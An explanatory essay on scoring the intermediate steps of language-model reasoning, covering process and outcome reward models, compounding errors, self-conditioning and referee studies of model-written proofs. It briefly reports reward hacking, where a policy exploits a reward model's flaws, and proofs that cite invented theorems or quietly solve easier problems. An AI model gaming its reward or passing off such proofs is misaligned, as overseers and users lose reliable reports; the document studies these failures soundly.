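# When Every Step Looks Good and the Answer Is Bad: Scoring the Steps of Language Model Reasoning

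## Steps, whole answers and two ways to score them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, answer hard questions by writing intermediate work, such as the lines of a calculation, the sentences of an argument or the commands an agent runs on a computer. Each piece can read well, and even be true, while the whole answer is wrong, misleading or harmful. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to address this by scoring the intermediate work as well as the final result. Much of their vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

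### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question x and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

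P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this procedure checks the finished answer. One can factor any distribution over texts this way, including one that gives all its weight to correct answers, so what matters is where the conditional probabilities come from. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had been trained only to predict the next token. Such a model can give a continuation high probability because people often write it, whether or not it is right. Later training can shift the probabilities towards answers that turn out well. A model can also write a check of its own work, but it generates the check token by token in the same way, and the check can repeat the mistake it was supposed to catch.

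A single token is usually too small to judge, so researchers cut the output into steps. A step is a unit that a person or a program judges separately, such as a sentence, a line of a solution or a tool call (an instruction that the model sends to another program). The prefix is the question plus the steps written so far. The trajectory is the whole sequence, from the question to the final answer or last action. The policy is the model that writes the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the policy as a function from the problem and the steps so far to the next step.

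The boundary between steps is a convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to start a new line for each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods that score every token, merge adjacent steps, or place the boundaries according to the model's confidence. The choice matters because a long step can hide a false clause among mostly sound ones.

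### A price that rises and falls

A price of 100 dollars rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. What is it now? Here is a wrong solution:

1. The price rises by 20%, to 120 dollars.
2. A cut of the same percentage undoes the rise.
3. So the price returns to 100 dollars.
4. Check: 100 × (1 + 0.20 − 0.20) = 100.

And a right one:

1. The price rises by 20%, to 120 dollars.
2. 20% of 120 dollars is 24 dollars.
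3. The price is now 120 − 24 = 96 dollars.

In the wrong solution, only step 2 introduces an error. The cut applies to 120 dollars, so it removes 24 dollars, but the rise added only 20. To undo the rise, the seller would have to cut the price by one sixth, or about 16.7%. Step 3 gives the wrong price, but it follows logically from steps 1 and 2, so its error comes from step 2.

The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, but the equation is wrong for this problem because adding and subtracting 0.20 treats both percentages as shares of the original 100 dollars. Successive percentage changes multiply, so the correct result is 100 × 1.20 × 0.80 = 96 dollars. For a rise and a fall at the same rate r, the combined factor is (1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r². Step 4 leaves out the r², which here is 0.04, or 4 dollars. It repeats the mistake in step 2 but looks like an independent check, so it will probably make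 a hurried reader trust the answer more.

Lightman and colleagues print a real solution built much like this one. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 possible outcomes, but it counted only five favourable ones, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour and could return either. The remaining lines follow from the wrong count and give 1/6 instead of 1/3. The model the researchers trained to score steps also missed the error.

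The first error is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what comes before it. Researchers mostly agree on how to treat it but disagree about the steps after it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check solutions to difficult mathematics, instructs graders to mark every step that rests on an earlier error as incorrect, so steps 2, 3 and 4 of the price solution all fail. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) tells its grader to look only at the transition from one step to the next, so step 3 passes. For most of their data, Lightman and colleagues had people stop labelling at the first error, so steps 3 and 4 would have no label. "Most steps were correct" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

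### Good steps and good answers

A step can be good in at least three ways. It can be fluent, meaning it reads like competent writing of its kind. It can be true, or valid, meaning it follows from the steps before it. It can also be useful for the task. For example, the claim that a percentage cut undoes an equal percentage rise is fluent, but it isn't true, valid or useful.

Validity and usefulness are also separate properties of a step. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) calls them coherence and utility. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42. A step has utility if it contributes to reaching the correct final answer, and one way to measure this is to estimate the probability of reaching that answer from that point. Lightman and colleagues made a similar distinction in their labels. A neutral step was correct and reasonable, and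 a positive step also made progress towards the solution. Early in the project, labellers picked acceptable steps one at a time and the model continued from them. Many of the resulting solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that hardly moved towards an answer.

The requirements for a whole trajectory are different. Its final answer should be correct, and it should not mislead or cause harm. The following chapters are about the gap between these requirements and the ones for steps.

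The size of the gap depends on the kind of task. In mathematics, if every step is valid and the last one answers the question, the answer is correct, so a wrong answer must contain a bad step or be missing one. An answer can mislead, however, without containing a false step. Suppose a customer asks whether a coat costs the same as last year, and a chatbot truthfully replies that the shop raised the price by 20% in spring and cut it by 20% in autumn. Many customers will conclude that the old price is back, although the coat is now 4% cheaper. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on consequences that no single step reveals. Uesato and colleagues raise the concern that innocuous-looking decisions may have large effects in aggregate, but they did not test it.

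In PRM800K, the collection of step labels for mathematics solutions that Lightman and colleagues released, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions end in a correct answer. These are not the rates a model would normally produce, because the researchers deliberately showed their labellers wrong solutions that looked convincing. Labelling also usually stopped at the first error, so many later steps were not counted. The figures still show that a large body of wrong solutions can consist mostly of correct steps.

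A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model worked out six masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, which is right. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that a test that looks only at final answers cannot separate a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that has found a shortcut. It adds that when an agent acts on its intermediate steps, one wrong step can spoil what it does next even if the final answer is correct.

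### Outcome and process reward models

A reward model reads a policy's output and returns a score. Liu and colleagues write p for the problem and τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ) for the steps of the trajectory. An outcome reward model computes one score for the whole:

r = R(p, τ)

A process reward model, or PRM, computes a score for each step in the light of the steps before it:

rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ)

For problems with known answers, a program can label solutions for training an outcome reward model by comparing final answers. A PRM needs labels for individual steps, which come from human readers or automatic procedures. An ideal outcome reward model gives the wrong price solution a low score without indicating why, while an ideal PRM gives a high score to the rise to 120 dollars and a low one to the claim about equal cuts. Lightman and colleagues think this is why step labels help so much in training.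 A model trained only on outcomes has to infer where each failed solution went wrong, and on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error, another "wrong" label adds little information.

Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model, like their PRM, made a prediction after every step, but its training label at each step was whether the full solution ended in the right answer. Its score halfway through a solution therefore estimates the chance of eventual success, while the PRM's score at the same point estimates whether the steps so far are correct.

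The simplest use of either score is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. A PRM needs an aggregation rule to turn its step scores into one number. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, report that early work used PRMs mainly for best-of-N. The usual alternative is majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer. If a policy reaches the wrong answer, 100 dollars, more often than the correct answer, 96, drawing more samples will not correct the vote, but a good enough reward model can still pick out the rare correct solution.

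Guided search uses the scores while the solution is still being written. The program samples several candidates for the next step, keeps the best one or few, and continues from there, so it can discard a false claim before later steps depend on it. Some versions can also return to a branch they had left. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward. The policy generates solutions, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. Because this changes the policy, which best-of-N and guided search do not, any flaw in the scores can affect what the policy learns.

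### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. In the outcome-based approach, they sampled solutions from a model, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model on them. In the process-based approach, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people. They then drew 96 solutions per problem and selected among them by majority vote or using a reward model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also measured what they call trace error, the share of solutions with the right final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

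| Training of the policy | Selection among samples | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process-based | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Final-answer accuracy was nearly the same under both kinds of training, but outcome-based training left many more bad steps in solutions with right answers. The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model, and the 19.8% figure becomes 7.9% if both annotators have to agree on an error and 31.7% if one is enough. The outcome reward model reduced trace error by a surprising amount, given that its training included no step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with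 the outcome labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than computing the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, because in mathematics bad steps rarely lead to good results.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked the narrower question of which kind of feedback produces the more reliable reward model. They kept the policy fixed, with no reinforcement learning, and used the much harder MATH problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. On 500 held-out problems, with up to 1,860 sampled solutions each, the solution the PRM scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of samples. On recent examination questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics,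 with 100 samples each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

The two reward models in this test had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not like-for-like. The researchers repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step feedback gave better results than outcome feedback at every amount of data. They see no real conflict with the earlier result from Uesato and colleagues, whose comparison was roughly between a small amount of step feedback (their PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions) and a large amount of outcome feedback. By their account, these perform about equally well, and the advantage of step feedback appears as the number of step labels grows.

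Both studies are now dated, since their results come from models of 2022 and 2023. Human labelling on that scale was expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how later work replaced much of it, for instance by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many end correctly. Outcome feedback has also regained popularity. Liu and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 and similar models with showing how much reinforcement learning can achieve when a program checks the result. They judge that PRMs are often the better choice for selection and search in multi-step problems if the step scores are reliable, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. One reason, according to *VeriGate* (2026), is reward hacking. A policy trained directly on a PRM's scores can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws, and so raise its score without reasoning any better.

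## How errors build up and spread through later steps

The damage from a bad step depends on how many other steps there are and on what the model writes next. The simplest estimate treats every step as a separate chance to fail. If each step is right with probability p, regardless of the steps before it, the probability that all n steps are right is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, ten steps are all correct about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s. The number is ln s / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the feasible task ten times longer, so slow progress on short tests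 can hide much faster progress on long ones.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the three assumptions behind the formula pⁿ: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from an error. If the model can recover, it can make an error and still reach the right answer, so pⁿ gives only the probability of a run with no errors.

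### False premises and doubtful premises

A valid step from a false premise usually leads to another false statement, as step 3 of the wrong price solution did. Suppose a model is adding up 25 numbers and makes a mistake on the fifth that leaves its total 7 too high. If it adds the other 20 correctly, every later total will also be 7 too high, so one mistake makes 21 of the 25 totals wrong.

Errors spread the same way when agents carry out tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes runs in which a missing filter or a wrong column in an early table went unnoticed, and later steps used the table as if it were correct. The output was internally consistent but wrong. Agents also tended to fix the local symptom instead of going back to check the underlying assumption.

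Premises that are only likely cause a different problem, because likelihood does not pass along a chain of steps as truth does. It is true that penguins are birds and that most birds fly, but penguins do not fly. "Most birds fly" is a reason to expect a bird to fly only when nothing more is known about it. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied such failures in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965) and found that standard logic is unsafe for inferences about "if" sentences when learning a new condition would make someone withdraw a premise. Anyone who accepts "if it is a bird, it flies" will withdraw it on learning that the bird is a penguin.

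Even a perfectly valid argument can lose certainty if its premises are uncertain. Define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n)

This result is central to Adams's probability logic, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it first. It holds because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

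With three premises at 0.95 each, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.85. With twenty, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the lower bound falls to 0. A lottery with twenty tickets and exactly one winner shows that this worst case can occur. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.95. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

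If the twenty premises were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In the lottery, that probability is 0 because exactly one claim is always false. If one shared cause made the premises either all true or all false, it would be 0.95. So when premises aren't independent, pⁿ can be too high or too low.

Adams and Levine observed in 1975 that when every premise is nearly certain, a conclusion can be very uncertain only if it depends on many premises. A refined version of the bound on the conclusion's uncertainty leaves out premises that the conclusion does not need. So a long solution with few essential steps can be more reliable than its length suggests.

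### The best next step and the best path

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, but it may not produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives first step A a probability of 0.6 and first step B a probability of 0.4. The best continuation of A has a probability of 0.3, so the whole path has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The best continuation of B has a probability of 0.9, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The path through B is twice as probable, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it has already discarded B.

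The numbers in this example are probabilities of text, and the most probable text can still be false. The arithmetic is the same if the numbers are estimates of quality, so a guided search that keeps only the best-looking next step can discard the start of the best solution. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions at once. If it kept two in this example, it would keep both first steps and find the better path one step later.

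### Why one mistake makes the next more likely

A language model's first stage of training, on text that people wrote, is similar to imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell bounded how much an imitation learner's mistakes can accumulate. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the bound, a learner with error probability ε per step loses at most on the order of εH² over H steps, and never more than H.

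The square in the bound comes from the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner is completely lost from then on, it gets that step and all later ones wrong, a total of H − t + 1. With an error rate of 1%, such a learner averages about 0.5 bad steps in a ten-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 and 1 for a learner that recovers immediately. The usual explanation is that experts seldom make the learner's mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from them. The bound is for the worst case, and a real language model is not always lost after one error.

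*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) documented an early example with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers asked three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the time, the models answered yes or no in the first token, before any working, and then justified the answer. GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked each model about its false claims in a fresh conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could therefore recognise many of their claims as false, and had apparently made them to stay consistent with an answer they had already given.

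Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers, but about 95% of those that remained contained a snowballed claim. Zhang and colleagues suggested that beam search might help, but they could not test it through OpenAI's interface. Newer models usually reason before they answer, which keeps them from committing to yes or no in the first word. Finding out whether earlier mistakes cause later ones required a cleaner test.

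Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

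The researchers also measured the accuracy of each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. This measure leaves out inherited errors, but it still fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models did not avoid this. The researchers call the effect self-conditioning. They think it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations, and after a history full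 of mistakes, another mistake is likely. The finding contradicts two of the assumptions behind pⁿ, since the error rate changes during the task and depends on earlier errors.

Models prompted to write out their reasoning before each answer still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded them for getting the task right instead of continuing the text. It may also be because they worked out each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Telling models to check their previous total worked less well. Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the check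 itself.

In a separate test, the researchers asked models to add a long list of numbers in one go. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while large models without written reasoning could not complete more than six. If overall accuracy is pⁿ, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per step to get this result, though it may also have corrected some errors along the way.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and estimated that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop. They caution that judging whether a step is correct on these tasks is subjective.

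Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that removing an error from an agent's history can make later steps less accurate if the error has already changed something outside the text. They stopped agents at 319 points where one had entered a wrong value in a plan, edited the history, and had another model continue. The model got 66% of the remaining entries right when a note pointed out the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative but the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. The note came from the user and the rewritten entry from the agent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the false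 record.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Yann LeCun uses pⁿ to argue that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides define e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Better training can reduce e, but unless e reaches zero, the probability of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. Miranda calculates that this probability halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, or about every 700 if e is 0.1%.

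LeCun's slide includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the assumptions describe real models.

One reply is that most tokens carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate a small number k of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest:

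P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They argue that the error rate for non-key tokens, e_non, approaches zero as context accumulates. Many errors on these tokens, such as choosing a slightly different synonym, don't affect the answer. Errors on key tokens tend to cluster, because later text stays consistent with the wrong choice. If the number of key tokens, k, stops growing once the main decisions are made, a longer answer is no more likely to be wrong than a shorter one.

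The argument is weakest in its last condition, that k, the number of key tokens, must grow more slowly than the text to avoid exponential decay. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If the share stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to length and accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. For example, if the error rate is 1% on key tokens and zero elsewhere, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 40% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens is correct only about once in 8,500 tries. Arbuzov and colleagues present the slower growth of k as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that they have not fitted their formula to data.

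The pⁿ estimate changes more if the model can recover from errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that the success of written-out reasoning already refutes LeCun. Miranda proposes a more precise alternative, in which a model can leave the right track and later return to it. Suppose it leaves with probability e = 1% at each step and returns with probability r = 10%. As the answer gets longer, the probability that the model is on track settles at r / (e + r), or about 91%. The chance of a flawless run of 100 steps is still only 37%, but a correct answer no longer requires one. Miranda suggests testing this alternative against pⁿ on real systems but reports no results. The value of r also depends on the kind of error, and it is close to zero for an agent that has already sent the wrong email.

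### How often models repair errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, finding the first error and producing a correct solution. Many tests begin by planting a mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, inserts a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and lets the model continue.

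In a similar experiment, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models carried the planted error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of continuations. They corrected it in 26.9%, and in the other 45.3% they reached the right answer without mentioning it. These shares depend on the grading method, and under a simpler set of rules, 43.0% of continuations ended in a wrong answer. By either method, more than half reached the right answer despite the error. The cases where the model never mentioned the error suggest that the answer did not always depend on the step containing it. However, models may recover more easily from a planted error than from one of their own, which may come from a misunderstanding that persists.

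Recovery rates look lower in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which examined failures that arose in the models' own reasoning. When the researchers detected no failure, both thinking models and ordinary instruction-following models were right 96–99% of the time. After a failure, thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but their recovery rate on one of these tasks, VisualPuzzles, was only 23.0%. Ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

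On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, thinking models had more logical failures than ordinary models (51.1% against 41.4%) but recovered from them much more often. Counting bad steps would make the thinking models look worse and would not measure how many of those steps they later corrected.

Models may fail to repair an error because they don't detect it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four fairly small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that detecting errors while writing was the main bottleneck. But even when given the error's location, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Expressions of uncertainty inserted from outside did steer them away from wrong paths. This supports using a separate system, such as a PRM, to detect errors, though the policy must still be able to use the warning.

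*The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses an "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones lie deeper in the solution's structure and are harder for the model to fix on its own. If the hypothesis is right, e and r could both fall as models improve.

### Evidence from long tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work, which is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. On this model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. But in METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025),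 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, with an extra parameter for whether risk rises or falls during a task. A value of 1 means constant risk, and lower values mean falling risk. The value was near 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. The assumption of a constant error rate seemed too pessimistic, because agents became less likely to fail the further they got.

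But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like this can also arise from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 1% per minute on half of the tasks and 10% per minute on the other half. The average rate across all tasks starts at 5.5%, but after 50 minutes it has dropped to about 1.1% because almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks.

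Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these explanations apart. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises, both will succeed more often than that. In METR's public data, Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested rising risk. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on.

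The repeated runs are also evidence against independence. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the risk of failure therefore seems to depend on the particular task rather than arising anew at each step.

Zhao's test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if that holds, an apparent rise in risk could mean that agents make more mistakes as they go, as self-conditioning would predict, or that longer tasks are harder for them in ways human working time does not reflect. Zhao proposes cutting off the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some of the runs.

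## Wrong proofs and misleading accounts built from sound parts

A proof can be wrong in only one line, and an account can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A reader who checks each part separately will find little wrong with either. The best evidence on proofs comes from mathematicians who refereed proofs written by models. The best evidence on true but misleading accounts comes from tests of automatic fact-checkers and from experiments on what gets lost in discussion.

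### One false premise in a polished proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research that had no published answers. Their paper, *First Proof* (2026), calls the project a first attempt to measure whether AI systems can solve research-level questions without an expert's help. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems the mathematicians tried, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct.

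The mathematicians graded the answers to their own questions and described what had gone wrong. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorted these accounts into four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Example from First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | Invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution | Cites lemmas from a well-known paper in topology that do not exist |
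| Premise smuggling | Asserts a substantial claim without proof or citation, as if it were common knowledge | Assumes that two probability measures are equivalent when they are not |
| Silent reformulation | Solves an easier, related problem | Swaps the polynomials in the question for a simpler family |
| Local-to-global gap | Gets each local step right but never shows that they fit together | Smooths a surface near every corner without checking that neighbouring pieces agree |

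Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report counts only for fabricated citations and smuggled premises. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than those in First Proof, write eight proofs for three of the questions, and one of the two researchers audited the proofs by hand. None was correct, and each depended on at least one unjustified claim. A program matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers but could not determine whether the other six were real. The audit did not confirm that any source was invented.

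One of the eight shows that a proof can fail even when only a small part of it is wrong. The question was whether the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory, is equivalent to a copy of itself shifted by a smooth function. Two measures are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero. The right answer is no. Gemini wrote that the Φ⁴₃ measure μ is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field μ₀, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". This claim is false in three dimensions, and it is exactly the point the question tests.

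Once a reader grants the claim, the wrong answer follows easily. By a standard theorem, shifting μ₀ by a smooth function gives an equivalent measure. Writing T for the shift and ∼ for equivalence, the argument can run

μ ∼ μ₀ ∼ Tμ₀ ∼ Tμ

The first link is the false premise, the middle link is sound, and the last link is the false premise after a shift. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee judged that everything in the proof after the false premise followed correctly from it. A checker that tests only whether each line follows from the earlier ones can therefore catch the error only at the line that introduces the premise.

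Looking up the references would not have exposed this proof, because it gives none for the false claim. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried a program that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a second model whether the sentence hides an unproved claim. All five claims it confirmed were real failures, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had applied a real result where its conditions did not hold, without using any of the phrases the program searches for. One of these proofs relied on a genuine integral formula that does not cover the extra factor that the question was mainly about. To catch this kind of error, a checker has to know the theorem's conditions and compare them with the problem.

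A single auditor examined eight proofs by one model, which is too little evidence to show how common each failure is. Invented citations play a larger part in the First Proof mathematicians' own accounts of stronger models.

### What the referees rejected

In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues published a larger set of grades in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four systems on ten new problems and recruited about 30 specialists to referee the 39 resulting proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. The editors then gave it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to ask themselves whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

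Seventeen proofs passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. A common complaint was that the systems wrote out the routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest step, where they often appealed to "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain the claim.

In a problem about weighted sums of random variables, one proof depended on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. In a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed an invented theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement that the model had to prove, so the deduction from it was valid but trivial. Another system answered the same problem by proving a different, weaker theorem, so its steps could all be correct without solving the problem.

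*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned these proofs into a test for automatic checkers. It excluded the system whose proofs had the most errors and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 24 errors in 16 proofs, or 1.5 per proof. A rejected proof may therefore be mostly sound, although a referee who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list smaller ones.

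Some of the rejected proofs had the right answer. One problem was to determine whether a certain random equation has at most one invariant measure, a distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. It does, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof. But at the step it had called the key point, the model cited a result as holding everywhere, when the result holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

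The verdicts also give a rough estimate of how often a right answer comes with unacceptable reasoning. Four of the ten problems have yes-or-no answers. Twelve submissions on these problems argued for the right answer, not counting two that admitted they were only partial. The editors did not accept four of the twelve proofs, or a third. Uesato and colleagues found rates of 3.4% to 19.8% on school problems. The sample here is tiny, and three of the four failures were on the same problem. But a yes-or-no answer is easy to guess, so a right one is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

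Whether a gap makes a proof wrong also depends on the grader's standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one standard for olympiad proofs and another for research proofs. Under the olympiad standard, a missing key argument is a substantial error even if the final answer is correct. Under the research standard, a gap is minor if the solution states the necessary claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless someone has shown that the route fails. The same proof can fail the first standard and pass the second, so error rates from different studies are hard to compare.

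### Graded proofs in late 2026

Human grading of model proofs began with easier problems than the research problems the best systems now work on. The Open Proof Corpus, which the Bulgarian newspaper Аз-буки covered in *INSAIT и ETH Цюрих представят най-мащабното проучване на математически доказателства*, contains more than 5,000 solutions to competition problems by older models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with correctness labels from human experts.

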